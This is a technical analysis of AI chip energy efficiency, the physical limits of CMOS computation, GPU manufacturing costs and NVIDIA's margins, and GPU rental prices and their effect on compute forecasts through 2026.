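Dividing peak dense throughput by rated power gives the following efficiencies, in trillions of operations per joule:

| Format | H100, 700 W | Rubin, 1,800 W | Rubin, 2,300 W | Rubin relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.6–0.75 |
| FP16 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| FP8 | 2.8 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 2.7–3.4 |
| FP4 | – | 19.4 | 15.2 | – |

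The FP32 row probably understates both chips' efficiency, because a GPU with idle tensor cores may draw less than its rated power. The other rows may overstate it. Rated power is often only about two thirds of peak draw, according to a textbook cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, and NVIDIA doesn't specify which power setting Rubin needs to reach its peak throughput.

The gain at 16 bits is small for four years. Meta's MTIA chip had already reached 2.1 trillion FP16 operations per joule by 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). NVIDIA's efficiency rose much faster at 8 bits, by 28 to 36 percent a year. Comparing each chip's fastest dense format, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin, gives a rate of 52 to 62 percent a year.

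Long-run measurements of efficiency growth are higher than Rubin's FP16 gain. Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has risen 40 percent a year, a rate it repeats on its 2026 topic page, *AI energy use*. Del Sozzo and colleagues find a rise of 55 percent a year for NVIDIA's best GPUs at FP16, but their trend includes the jump when tensor cores arrived in 2017.

Supercomputers improved more slowly. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient machine went from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, a gain of about 31 percent a year. The latest rankings in the study showed no significant improvement.

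### The energy of switching

In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient conventional digital chips built from silicon transistors (CMOS) could eventually become by adding up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires between them. They considered 4-bit operations because shorter numbers need less energy.

The starting point is a law of physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

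E = k × T × ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. This is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, it is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the logarithm, but the difference hardly matters here.)

A transistor working at this limit would be useless, because heat would constantly flip its state at random. The chance of such an error falls roughly as exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between states, so a barrier of 10 kT fails about once in 22,000 attempts and one of 100 kT practically never fails. Ho and colleagues therefore allow 0.03 to 1 attojoule (10^-18 joules) per switch, or about 7 to 240 kT.

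Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that the minimum energy for reliable logic is about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, which lies in the upper part of this range. They add that neural networks could run below this minimum because they tolerate some errors. In their simulations, one of today's most advanced transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules, around 100 times the minimum.

The number of switches per operation is much less certain. A simple 4-bit multiplier has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. These use 6, 28 and 12 transistors each, for a total of 368, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 to allow for a more compact design. Typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in any clock cycle, so an operation needs at least 30 switches.

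A real chip needs far more transistors than a multiplier alone. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them work on FP16, that is ten times as many as a 16-bit multiplier needs. Ho and colleagues therefore set the upper end of their range at 3,000 switches.

Multiplying the two ranges gives between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule, with a midpoint of 1.9 × 10^16. (Midpoints here are geometric, halfway along a logarithmic scale.)

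### The energy of charging wires

Each switching transistor also has to charge the wire that carries its signal. The energy per operation is

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the capacitance per unit length of wire, L the length of wire per switch, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage.

| Factor | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per length | 2 pF/cm | 0.2–2 pF/cm |
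| Wire length per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | – | 30–3,000 |
| Voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V |

Wire capacitance has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry reports since 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Ho and colleagues still use a tenfold improvement as an optimistic upper bound.

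They estimate from the H100's power draw that the wire length per switching transistor is about 240 nm, or five times the gate pitch. This estimate is rough because it assigns all of the chip's power to its wires, but the transistors are about 100 nm apart, which suggests a similar scale. At the limit, they keep the factor of five and assume a gate pitch between 2.5 and 38 nm. The upper figure is the industry roadmap's projection for 2037.

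In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. At that voltage, however, it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Circuit studies find that total energy use is lowest near 0.2 volts, because below that level circuits run more slowly and leak for longer during each operation. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to control leakage and 0.3 to drive enough current.

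Ho and colleagues think wires already use more energy than transistors, but it is less clear whether they would at the limit, because the paper's summary and table disagree. The summary gives wires a range of 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, with a midpoint about a quarter of the midpoint for switching, so wires would use most of the energy. The factors in the table multiply to a maximum of 1.3 × 10^19, ten times higher, and a midpoint of 1.8 × 10^16, almost the same as for switching. Wires clearly use more energy than transistors only at the pessimistic end, where they use about 14 to 22 times as much.

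Leakage matters little. If 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older designs did, they would waste 520 watts, most of the H100's power budget. FinFETs leak so much less that Ho and colleagues estimate the total at about 0.01 watts. They leave leakage out of their final calculation, assuming voltage doesn't fall too far.

### The combined limit

Ho and colleagues drew random values from all these ranges, allowed for unknown correlations between them, and calculated the total energy many times. The geometric mean is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-16 joules) per operation. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the one-standard-deviation range is roughly 10^15 to 2.4 × 10^16 operations per joule.

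Dividing the FP4 limit by 16 converts it to FP16 for comparison with the H100, because FP16 numbers are four times as long and the conversion scales with the square of length. The estimated FP16 limit is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The one-standard-deviation range is 41 to about 1,040 times the H100's efficiency.

Rubin has FP4 circuits, so it can be compared with the FP4 limit directly. Its efficiency is 240 to 310 times below that limit, a larger gap than the H100's even though Rubin is more efficient. At FP16, Rubin's gap is 130 to 170 times. The FP4 gap is larger because Rubin is only 8.75 times as fast at FP4 as at FP16, while the conversion between the two formats assumes a factor of 16.

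Katti and colleagues, who cite Ho and colleagues among their sources, give a much lower limit on CMOS efficiency, at about 100 femtojoules per operation. That is 30 times the FP16 energy that Ho and colleagues calculate, and Rubin already uses only 51 to 66 femtojoules per FP4 operation. The 100-femtojoule figure is better read as a description of recent hardware than as a minimum.

### What the estimate leaves out

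The limit applies only to chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. Reversible or "adiabatic" circuits would recover and reuse most of that energy, but they require a very different design. Ho and colleagues also exclude analog circuits, computing inside memory, optical links and wires made of carbon nanotubes. Any of these could in principle beat the limit.

A more immediate problem is that the estimate covers only the short wires around the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from external memory. At that rate, running Rubin's memory at its full 19.2 trillion bytes per second would take about 770 watts. A program that needed all that bandwidth would use over 40 percent of an 1,800-watt budget even if the arithmetic used no energy. A 200-fold gain for the whole chip therefore also requires memory access that uses much less energy, or programs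 that do far more arithmetic on each number they fetch.

### How much remains without smaller transistors

The efficiency limit depends heavily on transistors shrinking further. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads (10^-18 farads) for a current transistor. Even at 0.2 volts, switching it would take 2.6 attojoules, more than the highest value Ho and colleagues allow.

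The table gives rough estimates of how much lower voltage could improve energy efficiency if transistors and wires kept today's dimensions. A transistor and 240 nm of wire have a combined capacitance of about 112 attofarads. The table assumes 300 switches per FP4 operation, the middle of the range Ho and colleagues use. The last column assumes efficiency keeps rising 40 percent a year from Rubin's level in 2026.

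| Case | FP4 operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's dimensions, 0.7 V | 6 × 10^13 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Today's dimensions, 0.5 V | 1.2 × 10^14 | 6–8 | 5–6 |
| Today's dimensions, 0.2 V | 7 × 10^14 | 38–49 | 11–12 |
| Limit by Ho and colleagues | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240–310 | 16–17 |

If shrinking ended and voltage couldn't fall below 0.5 volts, efficiency could therefore stop improving in the early 2030s, about when FP32 throughput levels off in the 2022 forecast. A design with fewer than 300 switches per operation would postpone that date. Running at 0.2 volts would leave more room for improvement, but transistors switch much more slowly at that voltage, so a company would use less electricity but have to spend more on chips for the same throughput.

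The 2022 edition of the IRDS, the chip industry's roadmap, projects that by 2037 voltage will fall to 0.6 volts and gate pitch to 38 nm, with no change in wire capacitance. These changes would make charging the wires only about 1.7 times as efficient. Most of any larger gain would have to come from circuits and software.

The estimate of 16 to 17 years to reach the full limit also depends on the assumed rate of improvement. At the 55 percent a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Rubin's successors would reach it in 12 to 13 years. With a doubling every 2.7 years, which Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs at FP32, they would take 21 to 22 years. At 12 percent a year, the faster of the two FP16 rates between the H100 and Rubin, closing the FP16 gap would take more than 40 years. The limit is also uncertain by a factor of five, which shifts the date by about five years in either direction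 at 40 percent growth.

### The ceiling that electricity sets on FLOP per dollar

Even free chips would need electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. Multiplying by operations per joule gives the most computation a dollar could buy if the hardware cost nothing:

| Chip and format | Operations per dollar of electricity |
|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 5.1 × 10^19 |
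| Rubin, FP16 | 6.3–8.0 × 10^19 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 5.5–7.0 × 10^20 |
| Limit by Ho and colleagues, FP16 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| Limit by Ho and colleagues, FP4 | 1.7 × 10^23 |

For now, the hardware costs much more than its power. An H100 running at 700 watts for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at this rate, a tenth of its $30,000 price in 2023. Each dollar of the purchase price buys 5.2 × 10^18 FP16 operations over the chip's life. At the physical limit of energy efficiency, a dollar of electricity would buy about 2,000 times as many.

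Epoch AI's *GPUs power usage in AI data centers* estimates that a data centre at peak load uses 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs. The rest of the server multiplies GPU power by 1.53, other computing equipment by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. These factors come mainly from a Blackwell system. If they also held for the H100, its full electricity bill would be about $7,500, a quarter of the chip's price, and every figure in the table would fall by a factor of 2.44.

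Electricity will probably make up a larger share of costs with newer chips. A Rubin GPU would use $7,900 to $10,100 of electricity over five years, and that would stay at a tenth of the purchase price only if the GPU cost at least $79,000. Ho and colleagues point out that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of making the chips, excluding the manufacturer's profit. If competition reduced that profit, electricity would make up more of the total cost.

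If hardware performance per dollar keeps growing 32 percent a year while energy efficiency grows only 12 percent, the cost of electricity would rise from a tenth of the hardware cost to the same amount in about 14 years. If efficiency grew 40 percent a year, electricity's share of the cost would shrink.

### The thousandfold target for 2035

Some researchers expect much faster progress. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, set a target of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. They predict a 100-fold gain in five years with high confidence, and the full 1,000-fold gain in six to ten years with moderate confidence. They divide the target into three factors:

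10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (silicon and its utilisation) × 5 (whole systems) = 1,000.

The 20-fold gain from silicon over ten years is less radical than the total suggests. It works out to 35 percent a year, which is slightly below Epoch AI's measured trend and within the limit that Ho and colleagues calculate. Part of it could come from keeping chips busier. Chen and colleagues say real systems often run at only 5 to 20 percent utilisation and want to raise that to at least 60 percent, which would get 3 to 12 times as much work from the same hardware. The energy saving would be smaller, because an idle chip draws less power than a busy one.

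Chen and colleagues say that moving data now takes far more energy than arithmetic. Their main hardware proposal is to move memory and computation closer together, by stacking them or by calculating inside the memory. They also propose optical links between chips, lower precision and models that need fewer operations.

The target is hard to test because it is measured in "intelligence per joule", which has no agreed unit. The three factors don't come from experiments either. A US Department of Energy roadmap, which Mamaluy and colleagues cite, gives more cautious figures for microelectronics, with a 100-fold improvement over ten years and a 1,000-fold improvement over twenty.

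### Cooling stacked dies

Stacking memory on a GPU saves energy by shortening the wires, but it also traps heat. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*, the GPU in simulations of AI training workloads by imec (2025) reached 141.7 °C with the memory on top, compared with 69.1 °C with the memory beside it and the same cooling. Neither the GPU nor the memory can withstand temperatures anywhere near 141.7 °C.

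The engineers lowered the peak temperature to 70.8 °C by merging memory stacks, improving how heat spreads through the silicon, cooling the package from both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed. Bits&Chips' *Imec halves peak temperatures in 3D HBM on GPU AI chips* reports that the slower clock reduced performance by 28 percent. Presumably the loss was less than half because the GPU spent some of its time waiting for data. The package still delivered more throughput per unit of area than the side-by-side design because up to four GPUs could fit in the same space.

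The result is encouraging for stacked memory, but it doesn't show whether NVIDIA can stack one GPU die on another, as it plans for Feynman, because both dies would produce a lot of heat.

Data centre buildings will have to change too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) reports that a rack of Blackwell GPUs draws up to about 120 kilowatts and that the planned Kyber rack will draw up to 600. Chen and colleagues say that 85 percent of data centres run at less than 30 kilowatts per rack.

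## Whether prices can keep falling once transistors stop shrinking

NVIDIA sells its datacenter GPUs for four to five times what they cost to make, so prices could fall a long way even if transistors never improved again. But cutting a profit margin lowers the price only once. For prices to keep falling after that, the manufacturing cost per operation would have to fall, and memory, the most expensive part of a GPU, has been getting more expensive.

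### The cost of making a B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* also estimates that NVIDIA's gross margin on the chip is about 80 percent. Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after manufacturing costs, and NVIDIA pays for research, software and staff out of it. The two estimates imply a price of about $32,000:

| Part of the price | Amount | Share of manufacturing cost | Share of price |
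|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% | 9% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Two logic dies | about $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Failed packages, power parts, board, assembly and testing | about $1,500 | 23% | 5% |
| NVIDIA's gross margin | about $25,600 | – | 80% |

The figure for the logic dies follows from the price of a wafer, the silicon disc on which TSMC makes them. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that most likely 60 percent of the dies work. A wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, so each good die costs

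$17,000 ÷ (64 × 0.6) = $443.

Many of these costs are trade secrets, so Epoch used ranges. It assumed that memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte and that 65 to 95 percent of finished packages pass their tests. At those yields, the dies and memory lost in failed packages add $200 to $2,000 to the cost of each working GPU.

Industry totals support a large margin. According to Epoch AI, the components of all AI chips designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $52 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the chips in Epoch's sales data, which also cover two Chinese makers, so components made up roughly a quarter of that spending. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026. This is a little below the estimate for the B200 alone, probably because the company sells many GPUs inside larger systems with lower margins.

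The logic dies make up only about 3 percent of a GPU's price, so cheaper transistors would barely change what a buyer pays. Shrinking transistors has mattered because it fits more arithmetic units into each package, which spreads the cost of memory, packaging and margin over more operations.

### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

A transistor gets cheaper on a new process only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer. TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices. Epoch's figure of $17,000 per wafer is for 4NP, the member of the 5 nm family that NVIDIA uses for the B200. The table gives the wafer price at which a transistor on each later process would cost the same as on 4NP, assuming equal yields and TSMC's typical mix of logic, memory and analog circuits.

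| Process | Density relative to the 5 nm family | Break-even wafer price |
|---|---|---|
| 4NP | 1 | $17,000 |
| N3E | 1.22 | $20,700 |
| N2 | 1.40 | $23,900 |
| A14 | 1.68 | $28,600 |

SemiWiki projects that a logic transistor will cost more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, which implies that TSMC's wafer price will rise by more than 15 percent, the gain in density.

Computing can get cheaper even if transistors get more expensive. Suppose an N2 wafer cost $34,000, twice as much as a 4NP wafer and well above the break-even price. With 80 percent of packages passing their tests, a B200 made on it would cost about $7,500 instead of $6,400. That is only 17 percent more, because the memory and packaging would cost the same. If the 40 percent higher density gave 40 percent more throughput, each operation would cost 16 percent less, but only for programs that can use the extra throughput without more memory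 bandwidth.

### The price per transistor since the A100

Buyers have already been through one generation in which transistors didn't get cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, compared NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers as part of an argument that AI hardware would improve too slowly to replace most human labour by 2043. They used launch prices in 2023 dollars:

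| Server | Price | GPU transistors (billion) | Transistors per dollar | FLOP/s per dollar, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | $183,000 | 169 | 0.9 million | 5.5 billion |
| A100, 2020 | $226,000 | 432 | 1.9 million | 22 billion |
| H100, 2023 | $349,000 | 640 | 1.8 million | 46 billion |

The price per transistor halved from the V100 to the A100, then rose about 4 percent with the H100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see this as part of a longer slowdown since the 28 nm generation, with the cost of a logic gate falling much more slowly than Moore's law would imply.

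Their table also suggests that computing can get cheaper even when transistors don't. The H100 server offered 2.1 times as much throughput per dollar as the A100 server, although its transistors cost slightly more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute the gain in throughput to a 40 percent faster clock, 50 percent more operations per transistor per clock cycle, and 50 percent higher transistor density. They expected the clock to stop contributing but thought better design could continue to help. Despite their pessimism about AI, they forecast that throughput per dollar would improve 10- to 100-fold over about 15 years, with a central figure of 38-fold, or 27 percent a year.

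They also warn that prices are a poor guide to costs. An A100 costs little to make once its production line exists, so NVIDIA will sell it for whatever makes it competitive with an H100. The price per transistor can therefore be similar in both generations even if manufacturing costs are very different.

Later chips show how much pricing matters. The next table uses prices for the GPU alone, in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI gives the H100's price directly, and the other prices are calculated from its figures for performance per dollar.

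| GPU and year of price | Price | Transistors (billion) | Transistors per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2023 | $13,000 | 54 | 4.2 million |
| H100, 2023 | $32,500 | 80 | 2.5 million |
| H100, 2025 | $26,000 | 80 | 3.1 million |
| GB200, 2025 | $37,000 | 208 | 5.6 million |
| GB300, 2025 | $42,000 | 208 | 5.0 million |

On these figures, the rise in 2023 was much larger than 4 percent, because the A100 was by then an older chip selling at a low price. The GB200 then offered 1.8 times as many transistors per dollar as the H100 did in the same year, although NVIDIA uses processes from the same 5 nm family for both. Less than half of the gain came from higher density, and the rest came from a drop in the price per square millimetre of silicon from about $32 to $23.

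A smaller margin could explain that fall. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the gross margin on the H100 above 85 percent. If it was 85 percent and the margin on Blackwell is 80 percent, the price of a chip with the same manufacturing cost would drop by 25 percent, close to the 27 percent fall in price per square millimetre. The two margins come from different analysts, so the match may be partly coincidence.

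### How much of Google's advantage is margin

Google and Amazon get far more throughput per dollar from their own chips than NVIDIA's customers do from NVIDIA's. In Epoch's figures for the end of 2025, throughput per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price is 5.9 for Google's TPU v6e, 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 for NVIDIA's GB300.

Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what they pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's price includes its full margin. If NVIDIA's margin on the GB300 is also 80 percent, a buyer paying only what the chip costs to make would get five times as much throughput per dollar, and the chip's score would rise from 2.3 to about 12. Even with the GB300 rated at FP16 instead of FP4, the score would be about 8, still above the TPU's. Google's advantage therefore seems to come from not paying NVIDIA's margin, rather than from making chips more cheaply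 for the throughput they provide.

Outside customers can't count on getting the price Google pays for TPUs, because Google adds a margin when it rents them out. Epoch's figures leave out that margin. Google and its design partner Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs to other companies, but the data doesn't include those sales yet.

A chip's price can be far out of line with its performance. NVIDIA cut down the H20 to meet US export rules for China, and the chip scored only 0.32, yet buyers spent about $12 billion on it in 2024.

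### How many years of progress a margin is worth

Competition from Google, Amazon and AMD could eventually force NVIDIA to charge less. To compare that gain with normal progress, one can ask how long the usual trend would take to deliver it:

years = log(1 ÷ (1 − margin)) ÷ log(1 + annual growth).

If 60 percent of a GPU's price is margin, removing it leaves 40 percent of the price, so each dollar buys 2.5 times as much performance. Performance per dollar takes 2.7 years to rise that much at 40 percent growth a year, or 3.3 years at 32 percent.

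Sixty percent is a reasonable upper limit for a complete AI system, which also contains servers and networking equipment with lower margins. For the GPU alone, removing an 80 percent margin would cut the price by a factor of five, equivalent to 4.8 years of price-performance improvement at 40 percent a year. No company would sell at cost for long, because it has to pay its engineers. A fall in NVIDIA's gross margin from 75 to 50 percent is easier to imagine, and it would halve the price, equivalent to about two years of improvement.

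The gain from lower margins can't be repeated. If margins fell gradually during the 2030s, performance per dollar would keep rising for years after chips had stopped improving. Once margins stopped falling, prices could fall only as fast as costs.

Competition has not reduced NVIDIA's margin so far. NVIDIA reported a margin of 74.8 percent for late 2026, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier, while its revenue doubled. When buyers want more chips than the industry can make, rivals can sell everything they produce without undercutting NVIDIA by much.

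### Older factories and longer-lived chips

If transistors stop shrinking, that could itself lower some costs. A leading chip factory has to earn back the price of its machines before newer processes draw customers away. Without newer processes, the machines could stay in use much longer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list longer machine lifetimes and economies of scale among the plausible routes to much cheaper chips, and they expect costs to fall as production lines mature.

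Savings on logic dies alone would reduce the cost of making a GPU only slightly. If, for example, machines accounted for half the price of a wafer and their working life tripled, the wafer would become a third cheaper. But logic dies, including those lost in failed packages, account for only about 17 percent of the cost of making a B200, so that cost would fall by 6 percent. If memory factories also achieved the same saving, it would fall by about a quarter.

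Keeping the GPUs themselves in use longer would probably help more. An owner who expects much better chips next year must charge a high rent now, because the old chip will soon have to compete with them. If performance per dollar rises 40 percent a year, the competitive rent for an existing chip falls by 29 percent a year. To recover the purchase price over five years, the owner needs a first-year rent of

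1 ÷ (1 + 0.71 + 0.51 + 0.36 + 0.26) = 35 percent of the price.

If progress stopped and rents stayed level, an annual rent of 20 percent of the chip's price would be enough to recover that price over five years. If the chip lasted ten years, 10 percent would be enough. Renting computing would then cost less than a third as much as before, for the same chip at the same price. This estimate ignores interest, repairs and electricity, which all matter more over ten years. This is also another gain that can happen only once.

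Old GPUs have already lasted longer than many investors expected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years, which they considered too long. By early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran for another four years. But they renewed because newer chips were scarce, so the renewals don't show how long GPUs would stay in use if chips were plentiful.

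### More expensive memory and larger packages

Manufacturing costs have been rising. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With errors in all the component estimates, the later figure could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent. The share for logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent, while the share for packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent.

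Part of the increase came from putting more memory on each chip, which benefits buyers. The B200 has 2.4 times as much as the H100. But memory prices jumped in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that first-quarter contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two common types of server memory, were four to five times as high as a year earlier. In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Epoch AI expected high-bandwidth memory's share of those costs to rise further in 2026. It also noted that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital spending to higher component prices, and that Meta raised its plan by $10 billion, citing the same cause.

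How much higher manufacturing costs raise GPU prices depends on whether NVIDIA keeps its percentage margin. If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make instead of $6,400. Passing on only the extra $3,600 would raise the B200's price by 11 percent, while keeping the margin at 80 percent would raise it by 56 percent, to $50,000.

NVIDIA appears to be passing on at least some of the increase in its costs. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) links the company's revised pricing strategy for its next financial year to rising costs. Akash Network (2026), which sells cloud computing, cites two news reports of 15 to 17 percent price increases on Blackwell and Rubin systems shipping in early 2027. A 16 percent increase would lower performance per dollar on those systems by 14 percent, canceling about half a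 year of progress at the long-run rate.

Larger packages don't by themselves lower the cost per operation, because their cost rises along with their throughput and assembly failures add to that cost. Based on the B200's figures, if everything in the package doubled and the share of packages that pass their tests fell from 80 to 65 percent, each operation would cost 17 percent more.

A larger package could lower the cost of throughput if NVIDIA added dies without adding memory, because the dies are the cheap part. Four B200 dies with the original 192 GB would cost about $8,600 to make, assuming packaging costs doubled and yields stayed the same, and would provide about 1.5 times as much throughput per dollar. But each operation would have half the memory bandwidth, so much of the gain would disappear in tasks such as generating text, where memory bandwidth already limits speed.

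Over the long run, NVIDIA's GPU prices have risen much more slowly than throughput. Epoch AI finds that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Without further gains from transistor density, circuit design or shorter number formats, making GPUs bigger would mostly make them more expensive.

### Rental prices in 2026

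Many AI developers rent GPUs instead of buying them, and rents can change much faster than the hardware. Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* reports that H100 rents fell by 64 percent as supply caught up with demand after the shortage of 2023 and early 2024. Renters therefore got 2.8 times as much computing per dollar from the same chip. A few providers charged as little as $1 an hour, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated in 2023 to be the minimum hourly cost of buying and powering an H100 over five years.

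Rents then rose again. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI agents and for image and video generation grew faster than supply, though most people in the market had expected H100 rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Server makers also raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new sites.

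The rental price increase reduced the amount of computing a dollar could rent by 28 percent in five months. At the long-run growth rate of 32 percent a year, hardware price-performance would take 14 months to make up that loss.

Akash Network lists median rents for August 2026 on GPUs available without a long contract. Dividing peak dense throughput by these rents gives the computing a renter could get per dollar:

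| GPU | Rent per hour | FLOP per dollar, FP16 | FLOP per dollar, shortest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.38 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^18 (FP8) |
| H200 | $4.47 | 0.8 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^18 (FP8) |
| B200 | $6.22 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 5.8 × 10^18 (FP4) |
| B300 | $7.98 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 6.8 × 10^18 (FP4) |

At FP16, a B300 gave renters only 7 percent more computing per dollar than an H100, which came out three years earlier. The B300 mainly benefited renters who could use FP4, at which it gave 3.2 times as much computing per dollar as the H100 did at FP8. Renters clearly pay for more than peak throughput, since they paid 32 percent more for the H200 than for the H100, and the H200 has more and faster memory but does arithmetic no faster.

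Prices on short contracts also overstate what computing costs over the life of a data centre. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by annual payment per megawatt of capacity. Customers pay about $40 million on contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on three-year contracts, and $9.7 to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building the capacity costs $8.6 to $11.4 million per megawatt a year when spread over five years. The cheapest five-year contracts are close to the cost of construction, while the shortest contracts cost about four times as much.

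Most of that difference reflects scarcity and flexibility, and it can disappear quickly. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the hourly rent it charges for Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. That cut gave SpaceX's customers 41 percent more computing per dollar, about as much as a typical year of hardware progress.

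GPU rents are also an unreliable guide to what AI users pay. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that rents and AI token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

Shortages can also come from parts of the supply chain unrelated to transistor size. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, and memory became scarce in 2026. A change in GPU rental prices over a year or two is therefore weak evidence about whether chip technology has reached a limit. Manufacturing cost per operation at a fixed precision would be a better measure because it excludes the designer's margin and the premium for scarce GPUs, though it would still vary with memory prices.

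## What a ceiling would do to forecasts of available compute

If performance per dollar stopped improving in 2030, a dollar spent on chips in 2035 would buy between a seventh and a quarter of the computing power that recent trends imply. That loss is modest compared with the growth of the past few years, most of which came from higher spending. It would matter more if spending also slowed, because better chips would otherwise be the main remaining source of growth.

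### The compute identity

Compute forecasts generally rest on one identity:

compute bought = spending × price-performance × time in use.

Forecasters also multiply by utilisation, the share of peak throughput that the software achieves.

An example comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, puts the cost of a 2024 training system with 100,000 H100s at $4 to 5 billion, including servers and networking. The system performs 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. At 40 percent utilisation for three and a half months (9.2 million seconds), it delivers

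4.5 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 9.2 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP,

close to Nesov's own estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the largest models of that year.

Training time and hardware utilisation can't grow for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from 100-day training runs and expects them to stop lengthening at about nine months, which would make them 2.7 times as long. It puts utilisation between 20 and 60 percent, so a developer could at most triple it. Long-run growth therefore has to come from spending and price-performance.

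### What has driven recent growth

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when NVIDIA's H100 met the first surge of demand after ChatGPT, it had grown about sixfold. Dividing 2.5 by the 49 percent annual growth in price-performance leaves

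2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.7,

so spending grew about 70 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up, spending accounts for 57 percent of the growth.

The two series don't quite match, because Epoch AI measures computing power differently in each. For sales, it uses H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their dense 8-bit throughput. For price-performance, it uses TPP, which rates chips higher if they are especially fast at FP4. The 2.5-fold trend in sales also starts a year later and continues into 2026.

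The quarterly spending figures that Epoch AI published with the price-performance series show how much this matters. They add up to $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars:

| Change | Spending | Performance per dollar (TPP) | Computing power sold (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 |

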